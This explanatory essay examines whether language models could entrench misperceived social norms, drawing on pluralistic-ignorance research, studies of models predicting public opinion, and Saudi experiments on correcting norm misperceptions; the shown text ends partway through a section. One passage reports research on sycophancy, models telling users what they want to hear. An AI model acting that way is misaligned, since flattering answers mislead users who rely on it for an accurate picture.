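# Can AI Systems Entrench Misperceived Social Norms?

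## What is a misperceived norm, and how might an AI system keep one in place?

A social norm is a shared understanding of what people in a group do or approve of. Groups can be wrong about their own norms. Most members may think nearly everyone accepts a practice when many privately do not, and the practice continues because the doubters keep quiet. Psychologists have known about such errors for roughly a century. The newer question is whether AI systems, which learn from what people write in public and are widely consulted, could help sustain them.

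The standard example is student drinking. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of students at Princeton University. They asked students how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. Their guesses about the average student cannot have been right for the group as a whole, because the average guess would then have matched the average self-rating.

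The gap can be small. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked first-year students on the same campus the same two questions, with answers from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable). In September, the 143 students whom they later followed up rated their own comfort with drinking at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. The difference of about 0.8 points was less than a third of the standard deviation of the students' own ratings. Students also overestimated how much their peers agreed with one another. In the 1993 data, as Merdes (2017) describes them in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, students' own preferences were spread roughly evenly over the scale, while their guesses about others clustered around a higher value.

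One of the four 1993 studies followed students over a semester. The men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly believed existed, and the women's did not. The men's result is worrying because it means that a mistaken belief about other people's attitudes can change one's own. It is also less settled than its fame suggests. Among men in the 1998 sample, the gap closed because their estimate of the average student's comfort fell from 7.87 to 7.12 over the following months, while their own comfort hardly changed (7.15, then 7.05). Schroeder and Prentice guess that these first-year students may have held their picture of campus opinion more loosely than the second-year students of 1993, or that several years of university campaigning about alcohol may have given them better grounds for revising it.

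### The terms, and what they leave out

A person's private opinion is what they think of a practice when answering in confidence. In the drinking studies, it is students' rating of their own comfort. The perceived norm is what a person believes others think or do. Expressed opinion is what people say or write in public, and it may differ from private opinion. Students at Princeton conformed outwardly despite private misgivings, so anyone who watched them at parties would not have seen their doubts. The perception gap is the difference between the share of people who hold a view and the share people believe hold it. On a rating scale, it is the difference between the real average and the average people suppose. A misperceived norm is a perceived norm with a large perception gap.

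Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold another. The review article *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early example, a survey that Daniel Katz conducted for his dissertation and published with his teacher Floyd Allport in 1931. Most White fraternity members at the time voted to keep racial minorities out of their fraternities. When asked privately, a majority had no personal objection to admitting them, but those in favour believed that they were the minority. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for voting or speaking against one's private view because of the social consequences of revealing it. This is one reason why public text may be a poor guide to private opinion.

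Merdes distinguishes the two cases as relative and absolute pluralistic ignorance. In the relative kind, people misjudge the average, as with drinking. In the absolute kind, the group ends up with the option that its majority likes least, as the fraternities did. He regards the relative kind as more basic because a binary choice can turn it into the absolute kind. A modest error about the average is enough if it changes the supposed norm from yes to no, or from no to yes. People ask chatbots many yes-or-no questions ("is it normal to...?"), so a small skew in an answer could matter more than its size would suggest.

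Researchers also separate descriptive norms, which concern what people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of. The 1993 result is about approval, but mistakes about behaviour are also common. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* cites a nationwide American study in which 71% of college students overestimated how much their peers drank, and another in which students estimated that their peers drank about twice as much as they reported drinking themselves. Some of that gap could come from students understating their own drinking. Schroeder and Prentice looked for signs of this in their sample and found no link between how much students reported drinking and how much they feared being judged, which is evidence against understatement but doesn't rule it out.

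Pluralistic ignorance is easily confused with the false consensus effect, which is the tendency to overestimate how far other people agree with oneself. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* explains that the two are different statistics and can appear in the same data, even though they sound like opposites. False consensus is a positive correlation between people's own positions and their guesses about others, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the average position and the average guess. For example, five imaginary students might rate their own comfort with drinking at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and guess that the average student's is 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 respectively. More comfortable students make higher guesses, so there is false consensus. There is also pluralistic ignorance, because the average guess is 8 and the true average is 6. An error shared across the group remains in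 the average guess, whereas errors that only lean towards each person's own view tend to cancel out.

A misperceived norm also differs from ordinary disagreement. If students on a campus are evenly split about drinking and know it, they disagree but have no perception gap. A norm that some people resent is not necessarily misperceived either. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes towards tattooed teachers, argues that the gap should be measured directly, by comparing what people privately believe with what they think others believe. Studies that record only the perceived norm cannot show whether the perception is accurate. The same comparison is needed for AI systems. If a chatbot says that most people approve of a practice, and they do, there is no misperception to entrench, even if critics dislike the practice.

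### How the error could pass through an AI system

In a small group, people misread those they observe directly, as when nobody in a lecture asks a question and each confused student concludes that the rest have understood. In a large group, nobody can observe everyone, so people infer the norm from the members they happen to see, who are often unusual. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* gives the example of prison guards and prisoners. Those with the most hardline views were the most likely to regard themselves as spokesmen, so each side thought its own members were more hostile to the other side than they were. An AI system belongs with the large-group case because it gives people a new way to infer what strangers think, and it is built from what the more visible people have written.

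A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text (web pages, books, forums, computer code), adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. The model picks up grammar and facts, and also the attitudes that people tend to express in writing about drinking, marriage or tipping. It can then continue a text well but does not answer questions reliably, so a second stage follows. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train another model to predict those marks, then adjust the first model towards answers that would score highly. They now also use ratings from other AI systems and automatic checks. Opinions can enter the model at both stages, through what people were willing to write and through what a rater is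 willing to mark as a good answer.

The suspected loop has four links:

1. The model learns expressed opinion, or people's guesses about each other, in place of private opinion.
2. People take the model's answers as evidence of what others think.
3. They change what they say or do to fit.
4. Later models learn from the text and behaviour that result.

Suppose students on a campus post freely about parties but rarely about their misgivings about drinking. A new student asks a chatbot whether people there mind heavy drinking, and reads that it is a normal part of social life. She keeps her doubts to herself and posts about the party like everyone else. The next model then trains on data that includes her cheerful post but not her doubts.

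An argument from robotics directly supports the first link. Engineers who want a robot to respect local norms might ask the locals which norms they prefer. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* objects that people in pluralistic ignorance will not answer candidly, since each expects the others to disapprove, and that a robot relying on their answers will keep following norms that many of them wish the community would drop. The objection extends to any method that treats people's words or actions as an honest report of their norm preferences. Training on public text seems to be such a method when developers treat the result as a guide to what people want. However, this argument concerns the method and does not measure how far any system is off.

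Any of the four links can fail. The training text may include anonymous surveys and confessional forums that bring the model's answers closer to private opinion. The student may treat the chatbot's answer as boilerplate, or she may believe it and still not drink. Her one post may be far too little to affect the next model, or the developers may filter it out of the training data. The loop requires all four links to hold on the same topic, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

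### Two ways for a norm to last

If the loop does run, it can end in either of two places. Say that 30% of students approve of heavy drinking and that students believe 60% do. In the first outcome the mistaken figure comes true: students adjust to the norm they imagine until something like 60% really do approve. A change of private opinion towards the perceived norm is called internalisation, and the men of the 1993 study are the model for it. Anyone who surveyed the campus afterwards would find no perception gap, and would conclude that the chatbot had been accurate all along. (Researchers in machine learning call a prediction that changes the thing it predicts "performative".)

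Beliefs about behaviour come true more easily than beliefs about approval. If students think that everyone drinks heavily, and drink heavily to fit in, the descriptive belief becomes correct once enough of them do it, even if none of them has come to like it. The injunctive belief, that other students approve of heavy drinking, stays false until people change their minds. A feedback loop could therefore make beliefs about conduct true while beliefs about private opinion remain false, which is roughly what pluralistic ignorance describes.

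In the second outcome, nobody's private opinion need move towards the norm. Suppose 60% of students used to approve and only 30% do now, but students still believe the figure is 60%. The norm's decline has stalled because the people who changed their minds do not know how many others have done the same. Merdes recounts a study by Shamir and Shamir of something similar in Israel before the 1992 election. Private opinion grew steadily friendlier to returning territory, while the perceived climate of opinion hardly changed. Shamir and Shamir attributed this to citizens' limited information, and especially to the strong influence of the conservative government of the time. Only the election, with its secret ballot, showed people what the country thought. In other cases, the misperception is corrected through a norm cascade, in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Anything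 that hides the first few speakers could delay the cascade, and a model trained on older text might do so simply by describing opinion as it was.

In the first outcome, the perception gap closes because private opinion shifts to match the perceived norm. In the second, the gap stays open or widens while private opinion keeps changing. A single survey could miss both, because it would find no gap in the first case, and in the second it would find a gap but not show how long it would have lasted without the AI system.

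An AI system is to blame only if it entrenches a misperceived norm, which here means making the norm last longer than it would have without the system, either by making it self-fulfilling or by delaying its change. Misperceived norms also exist without AI, as they did among the students of 1993. *The Illusion of Disapproval* notes that feedback from public behaviour and institutions alone can keep a perceived norm in place after private attitudes have shifted. News media and social feeds can also distort how people see norms. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites evidence that people around the world underestimate how many others worry about climate change, and attributes this partly to disproportionate coverage of climate change deniers.

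Whether a chatbot that overstates support for a norm leaves someone worse informed depends on what that person would have consulted instead. Suppose 30% of students approve of heavy drinking, and a student would estimate 65% from her feed but 50% after asking a chatbot. Her estimate after asking the chatbot is 20 points too high, but it is still closer to the truth than the one from her feed. A chatbot can also do more to sustain a misperceived norm than her friends would, even if it is at least as accurate as they are. Friends are wrong in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out across a campus. Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared error, and students who all ask the same system are likely to make much the same mistake.

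## Do AI systems learn what people privately think, or what they think others think?

A chatbot can pass on a misperceived norm only if the error has got into the model. This could happen in several ways. People keep quiet about what they think or say what they don't think, a small number of them write most of the text, much of the text is old, and the raters who judge a model's answers may go by what they suppose is acceptable. There is decent evidence that public text misstates private opinion. It is much less clear whether the distortion carries over into a model's answers, mainly because hardly anyone has asked models both what people privately think and what people think others think.

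### Silence, insincerity and who does the writing

Preference falsification, in Kuran's sense, adds insincere statements to the public record, while silence keeps sincere ones out. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how silence can reinforce itself. In what she called the spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their side look smaller than it is and gives others who share their view a reason to stop speaking too.

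Posts don't show the opinions that people held back, so *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed members of political forums on Reddit. Members who believed their opinion was in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and their opinions were half as likely as majority opinions to appear.

People here stay silent because they believe they are outnumbered, and under pluralistic ignorance that belief is often wrong. On the imaginary campus, 30% of students approve of heavy drinking, but students think 60% do. Suppose that the 70% who disapprove all believe they are outnumbered and post half as often as the rest. This alone raises the share of posts that approve from 30% to 46% (30 in every 65). If one in five of the disapproving students' posts also professes approval, to fit in, the share rises to 57%, close to the 60% that students wrongly believed. A model trained on those posts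 would reproduce the perceived norm quite well, even with no fault in the training.

Language models don't seem to account for this sort of silence in conversation. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) put AI agents into group discussions of a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. Most dissenters conformed in public. The experimenters then privately asked the dissenting agents what share of the group opposed the policy. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini estimated 66% on average, those on GPT-4o 49%, and those on Kimi-K2.7 42%. The prompts had already given the agents some beliefs about one another, so the discussion may explain only part of the error. Reading one conversation also differs from training on billions of pages, some of which report anonymous surveys.

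The people who speak up online are also few. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Facebook users react to false news, cites earlier work on the "90-9-1 rule", by which 90% of users only read, 9% comment or edit, and 1% create content. Of the 294,988 commenters in the study itself, 7.1% ever interrupted a discussion to challenge what was going on in it, and more than four in five of those did so only once. It is unknown how many of the others had doubts. The researchers did not know how many people saw each post, so they could not count the readers who never commented.

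If the 1% held the same views as everyone else, their text would still give a fair picture, but their views probably differ. *AI is changing more than your writing*, USC Dornsife's summary of an opinion piece by researchers at the university, reports that models tend to reflect people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male, because such people's values are the most common in English-language data online. This skew need not reinforce a misperceived norm. Where people overestimate how conservative their neighbours are, a surplus of liberal writers would push a model's answers back towards the truth, and perhaps past it. Silence and over-representation can therefore have opposite effects on the same topic, and nobody can work out the net effect by reasoning alone.

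Outsiders write some of the text about any given group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared GPT-4's answers in the role of a demographic group's member with answers from real members and from outsiders imitating them. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were closer to the imitations. The paper's proposed explanation is that phrases naming an identity appear more often in text about a group than in text by its members. The comparison measured similarity of wording, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 got anyone's opinions wrong. But a model trained mostly on what outsiders write about a group has learnt a perceived norm in a fairly literal sense.

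A model can also lose dissent that people did put in writing. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question from people in the United States, asked each person whether they thought their view differed from most people's, and had several models summarise the opinions. Every model's summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well. Some of this is harmless, because a summary should give less space to views that fewer people hold. But the study grouped people by how they thought their views compared with others', and it doesn't show whether a model would also underrepresent an actual majority that believes it is a minority.

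### Old text and present-day raters

Attitudes change, but the text that recorded them stays online. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which uses models to predict how lay people judge things like negligence and consent, calls the result a "democratic lag," in which a model keeps reflecting the majority views from when its training text was written.

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) looked for such a lag in survey data. They assembled 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question in the same country in two different years, and asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict how people had answered in each year. The two predictions tended to be too similar. Where opinion had shifted noticeably, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey result in 80–87% of cases, and each was closest to its own year's result in only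 9–15%. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed considerably between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave much the same answer for both years. For large shifts, the models got the direction of change right in 82–94% of cases on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a norm don't name a year. When Saha and colleagues left the year out, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. The models therefore don't reliably describe current norms, but this figure doesn't show that older text influences them more than newer text. Where only two surveys exist, a model with no bias towards older or newer answers would be closest to the newer survey half the time, and where there are more surveys, less often.

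More recent models still lag somewhat. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) how people in each of 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed position, but several years behind it, and they rarely reproduced reversals of a country's earlier trend. A lag of a few years hardly matters for a norm that changes slowly, but if a norm has changed quickly or reversed, the model's picture would be out of date in the same way as the perceived climate of opinion in Israel before the 1992 election.

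There is also evidence on the other side. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with successive survey waves for countries whose opinions the models already matched well, and found that they fit the latest wave best. The paper suggests that this may be because most of the people whose feedback shapes a model gave it recently, and they reward answers that suit present-day attitudes.

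If that is right, raters help with the problem of old text but may add an error of their own. A rater who sees nothing wrong with a tattooed teacher might still mark down an answer that says so because she expects her employer or the public to object, and her mark would then reflect a perceived norm. This is plausible, but researchers do not seem to have asked raters both what they think of an answer and what they suppose others would think of it. The closest work is *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), which acknowledges that the established survey method for measuring stereotypes does not ask participants for their personal opinion. Anyone who scores a model against such a survey may be rewarding it for knowing the perceived norm.

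Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, gives a reason for caution about blaming raters for misjudged norms. Researchers have commonly blamed sycophancy on raters, who like agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models at successive stages of training. Most of the sycophancy seemed to come from the initial training text and the curated example answers that models next learn to imitate, both of which come before training on human preferences. Misjudged norms might have a similar origin, but nobody appears to have run the same stage-by-stage comparison for them.

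### A benchmark that cannot tell the two apart

Models are very good at judging norms for everyday manners in the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours (such as belching, flirting and reading) with 15 situations (such as on a bus, in church and at a job interview) to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 participants, all American, who each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 scenarios, from 0 to 9. The researchers then described the scale to GPT-4.5 and asked it to estimate the average American rating for each scenario to two decimal places. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers.

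GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings. They missed the average by 0.68 points, and all 555 participants missed it by more. Strimling and colleagues later repeated the exercise with three models from the summer of 2025. They also scored the models' estimates after rounding them, because participants could only give whole numbers.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, estimates rounded |
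|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

A model can beat 555 people at describing what those same people think partly because the two sides did different tasks. The model estimated the average rating, while each participant gave their own. Someone who is perfectly happy with dancing in a lift, but knows that most people aren't, will honestly answer 8 and be counted as wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people misjudge norms more than models do. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that future studies give both sides the same task.

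The four models' errors were also correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60 for each pair across the 555 scenarios. All four overrated kissing at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underrated mumbling there, by 2 to 3. Strimling and colleagues suspect that films and books contain a lot of kissing in cinemas but little about the people sitting nearby. They think the models pick up the bad connotations of "mumbling" but not the fact that it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Whether or not these guesses are right, someone who doubts one chatbot's account of a norm and checks it with another is not getting an independent opinion.

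The larger difficulty is that the ratings could reflect either private opinions or perceived norms. Strimling and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is not so much a personal preference as an estimate of a shared norm. If so, a model that matches the average ratings has learnt perceived norms, but if participants gave their own opinions, it has learnt those instead. The data cannot show which is true because each participant answered only one kind of question. The distinction matters when people misjudge what others think, which presumably nobody does about drinking water on a bus. The study did not select scenarios for such misjudgements or measure them.

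Even a benchmark of purely private ratings might be too coarse to detect a misperceived norm. GPT-4.5, the most accurate model in the table, had an average error of 7.6% of the width of the 0–9 scale. The misperception that Schroeder and Prentice found at Princeton was 7.8% of the width of theirs. A model could repeat a misperception of that size on every scenario and still look about as accurate as GPT-4.5.

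### Predicting a misperception on request

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) examines a topic on which people badly misjudge each other. Its data come from a survey that asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but people guessed that only 43% would. The average gap across countries was 28.7 percentage points.

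Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict what people in each country had guessed. When the models had full background information on the country, Claude 3.5 Haiku did best. Its average error on countries set aside for testing was 4.6 points, close to the 4.8 points for a statistical regression fitted to the remaining countries. Llama 4 Maverick missed by 7.0 points, GPT-4o mini by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.8. Given only the country's name, Claude still came within 7.6 points.

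Powdthavee and Geiger varied how much information they gave the models, and at one stage provided the country's name and the real share of willing people. The average error of both Claude and Llama fell to about 5.4 points. The weaker models got worse, with GPT's error rising from 9.0 to 13.8 points and Gemini's from 13.0 to 14.9, because they relied too heavily on the real figure. Their estimates implied that people are better informed about each other than they are.

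A model might do well at this because it has read the results. The survey came out in February 2024, before the stated training cut-offs of all the models except GPT-4o mini. Powdthavee and Geiger therefore removed items of information from the prompt one at a time, and falsified some of them. Attaching one country's name to another's data changed the errors by less than a point, though the change should have been larger if the models were recalling figures by country. Replacing the real willingness figure with a false one, low where the real one was high and high where it was low, raised GPT's error by 5.3 points, Gemini's by 3.8 and Llama's by 1.6. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mostly infer the answer from the prompt, though they can't fully rule out recall. The argument is least convincing for Claude, the most accurate of the four. Its error rose by only 0.8 points with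 the false figure, which could be due to chance, and should have risen more if Claude was relying on that figure.

All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for those where fewer people are online. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to training data that mostly comes from richer places. Depending on the model, national income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in errors, and internet access for 8% to 24%. Accuracy also varied by topic. On 24 questions about support for climate policies in the United States, Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT's 17.0, while Gemini gave no usable predictions.

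This doesn't show that models repeat the misperception, because a well-informed person could make the same predictions. A pollster who knows that 69% of people are willing to pay can also tell you that people guess 43%. The full prompt gave the models the real willingness figure and told them to estimate people's beliefs about others. Powdthavee and Geiger never asked the models how many people are actually willing. A model might have answered 69%, 43% or something else, and we can infer little about which from its skill at predicting the guess. The country-name results do suggest that models already have some information about the perceived norm or can work it out, but they don't show when it would appear in an ordinary answer.

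### The two questions that would settle it

The deciding test is to ask the same model how many people approve of a practice (answer *a*) and how many people are thought to approve of it (answer *b*). The test needs practices for which surveys have measured both the share of people who privately approve (*p*) and the share that people on average believe approve (*q*).

If *a* is close to *p* and *b* is close to *q*, the model has learnt both what people think and how they misjudge each other. If both answers are close to *q*, it has learnt the perceived norm and reports it as the real one. If both are close to *p*, it has learnt what people think but not that they misjudge each other. GPT-4o mini and Gemini leaned towards this last pattern in the climate study, although the prompt had given them the true figure.

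The answer to the first question matters most for entrenchment, and it can have a score:

$$\lambda = \frac{a - p}{q - p}$$

A score of 0 means that the model's estimate matches private opinion, and 1 means that it matches the misperception. On the worldwide climate figures, an estimate that 60% of people were willing to pay would score about 0.35, because it is 9 points below the true figure of 69%, while the misperception is 26 points below it.

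One topic is not enough, because models have leanings that have nothing to do with misperceived norms. A model that overstates support for every liberal position would score well below 0 on climate, simply because people happen to err in the opposite direction there. The test needs topics on which people overestimate support as well as topics on which they underestimate it. One can then fit a line across all of them,

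$$a - p = c + \lambda\,(q - p)$$

where *c* is the model's general lean and λ is the part of its error that follows the human one. The surveys should be newer than the model's training data, and as private as possible, since people also falsify their preferences to interviewers. Some of the questions should sound like a user's and not like a pollster's. A model might produce an accurate percentage on request and still tell a worried student that everyone is fine with drinking.

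No published study seems to do all of this. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses an American election survey in which Democrats and Republicans place themselves and the two parties on scales for issues such as health insurance. Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to place the parties. They measured exaggeration with a number γ, which is how far an estimate puts a party from its own voters' average, in the direction away from the rival party, divided by the distance between the two groups' averages. If Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, a γ of 0.44 puts the Republican Party at 4.94.

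The survey's human respondents had an average γ of 0.44. The models ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3 8B) to 1.66 (GPT-3.5 and Gemini), so all of them exaggerated the difference between the parties more than people did, which would be a score above 1 on the λ scale. The models are old, and their figures varied so much from issue to issue that their ranking is unreliable. A more basic problem is that the question was about where the Republican Party stands, and a party's programme can be more extreme than its voters' views, so an extreme answer isn't necessarily a misperception. The same question about "the average Republican voter" would have been close to the ideal test.

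Other studies test whether a model can simulate a person who misperceives others. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had models answer as simulated Democrats and Republicans, on questions such as whether the other party would subvert democracy to win, to see whether a model answers as a group's members would or as outsiders imagine they would. The usual persona prompts fell short, but long life stories in the form of interviews brought the answers up to 87% closer to those of real partisans. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) takes its questions from Prentice and Miller's 1993 study and has simulated students rate how comfortable they, their friends and the average student are with drinking. Success at either task would improve simulations, but it wouldn't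 show what a model tells a real student who asks about campus opinion.

A growing literature asks models what the public thinks, but not what people believe others think. The results depend heavily on how the request is worded. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The model was asked either to answer twenty times as a member of a group, such as conservative white women, or to estimate once what percentage of the group would give each answer. Asking for percentages gave the more accurate distribution in 77% of cases. When the model answered as individuals, the answers were far too alike, which is also how the Princeton students pictured their peers. A chatbot's description of "what students think" in a sentence or two may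 resemble the individual answers more than the percentages, though the paper didn't test this.

Models can also err consistently in one direction. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, examined predictions that models made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine model set-ups compared overstated how many people had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o went above 80%. Access to web search did not reliably help. For Donald Trump, the errors were smaller and went both ways. Some of the difference could be a mismatch of populations, since the prompts asked about voters in an exit poll and several of the polls covered all adults, but that can hardly account for GPT-4o's predictions above 80%.

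The models would overestimate Harris's popularity if liberal writers were over-represented in the training text, but also if the models had absorbed a common belief that she was more popular than she was. Parikh and colleagues would have needed a survey of how popular Americans thought she was to choose between these explanations. The climate data already include both actual and perceived willingness for 125 countries. The remaining step is to remove the actual willingness figure from the prompt and ask the model to estimate it.

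## Does information about other people's views change what people do?

A model that reports a misperceived norm as fact can entrench it only if people act on what they believe about each other. Social scientists usually test this by showing survey results to some participants and comparing their behaviour with that of participants who did not see them. Beliefs about others do affect behaviour, though the effects tend to be larger on the day participants see the results than weeks or months later. However, nearly all of these experiments gave people true information, while the suspected loop depends on false information.

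### Saudi husbands and their wives' jobs

Less than 15% of Saudi women aged 15 or over had a job in 2017, and husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked whether men were keeping their wives from working partly because they misjudged other men's opinions. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his session. The men answered on their own phones, and every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen.

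Each man said whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in his session agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Overall, 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%. 72% of the men underestimated agreement in their own session.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the real results for their session. Afterward, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, interviewers reached 381 of the men by phone and asked what their wives had done since.

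| Outcome | Men not shown the results | Men shown the results |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service (same day) | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% |

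All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for employment, which the study was too small to detect. Some of the later figures are based on very small counts, and the percentages for job interviews correspond to 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other. The later figures also come from the husbands' reports, and a man who has learnt that his neighbours approve of working women may be more willing to mention his wife's job search to a survey interviewer.

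The sign-ups could explain part of the later difference, since wives on the service received weekly emails about vacancies. But Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the men who had seen the results still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support months later and, when asked a hypothetical question, more of them said they would sign their wives up for driving lessons, which were unrelated to the service. Even these men estimated support at only 57%, far below what the surveys found.

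If beliefs about other men were the cause, the results should have had the largest effect on men who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men whose guesses were not too high. Among those who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 30.9% to 28.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This pattern fits the explanation, but the difference in effect between the two groups is not itself statistically significant.

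A further experiment gave the information to women. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women who had shown interest in making survey calls from home a choice between that job and a one-day version of it in shopping malls, for 20% more pay. Before they chose, the company told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18% chose the mall job and 15% turned up to do it. Among those who were told, these shares were 15 and 11 percentage points higher. These outcomes come from the company's records, so they are harder to dismiss than the phone interviews.

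The perception gap among the men in Riyadh looks genuine. If they had merely given the researchers a modern-sounding answer, their low guesses about each other would have been right, so Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this in the national survey with a list experiment. Half of the men saw three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with those three statements plus the one about women's work. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agree with the added statement, without any man revealing his own answer to it. This method put support at 80%, against 82% for the direct question.

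The researchers didn't ask the men for their own views again after showing them the results, so they could not tell whether the men's private opinions had changed. Because 87% already supported women working outside the home, most of the effect probably came from men acting on a view they already held. Sign-ups also rose among the 65 men who had been opposed, by 10.9 points from 10.7%, but in so small a group the rise could be chance. Those men may also have changed their conduct without changing their opinion. The experiment does establish that conduct can change when the perceived norm changes, which is enough for the third link of the loop.

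### A related norm that people had judged correctly

A related norm that really is restrictive can limit the effect of correcting a misperception. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh three times during 2020 and found the original gap again. Students strongly supported women working outside the home, and every student who was clearly wrong about other students' support had underestimated it.

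The pattern was different for questions about mothers. Only 14% of the men and 23% of the women disagreed that family life suffers when the mother has a full-time job, and only 24% and 35% disagreed that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. Students estimated fairly accurately how common these views were, especially among men. When they were wrong, they mostly thought their peers were more relaxed about mothers working than they actually were.

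In the last survey, Alkhuzam and colleagues showed half of the students how many of their peers supported women's work. This made no difference to the students' own views, and no clear difference to how likely they thought they were to be working at 25 or 30 or how much they would pay for help with a CV. Students who had not seen the figures already put their chance of working at 25 at 83% on average, which left little room for an increase. Different obstacles may also explain the contrast with the husbands. Nearly two-thirds of the husbands said that their wives already had jobs, mostly at home, so worry about what the neighbours would think of a job outside the home was plausibly the remaining obstacle. For students picturing their future families, childcare may be a larger obstacle, and they do not misjudge other people's views about it.

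As a side effect, the correction lowered students' estimates of how many male students rejected the claim about preschool children, from 29% among those who had not seen the figures to 21% among those who had. The real figure in the first survey was 24%, so a slight overestimate became a slight underestimate. Only male students' guesses drove the change. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that men facing competition for jobs may have found it comforting to suppose that mothers would stay at home, though this is speculative. The result suggests that giving people an accurate figure for one norm can also change their beliefs about related norms.

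The subject of the information also seems to matter. In *Information and Social Norms* (2020), Aloud, Alrashood and colleagues told female students at a large Saudi public university about their female classmates' career aspirations, which the students had underestimated. This raised the students' own expectations of working. Perhaps students learn more about how women expect to manage a career alongside a family from their classmates' plans than from a poll on whether women should be allowed to have a career.

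### The wider record

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) gives a broader picture than any single experiment. It combines 81 papers from the previous two decades, covering 434 measured beliefs about other people and over a million observations, though its main analysis uses only the 53 papers with suitable data. The beliefs range from the number of immigrants in a country to neighbours' attitudes towards people with HIV.

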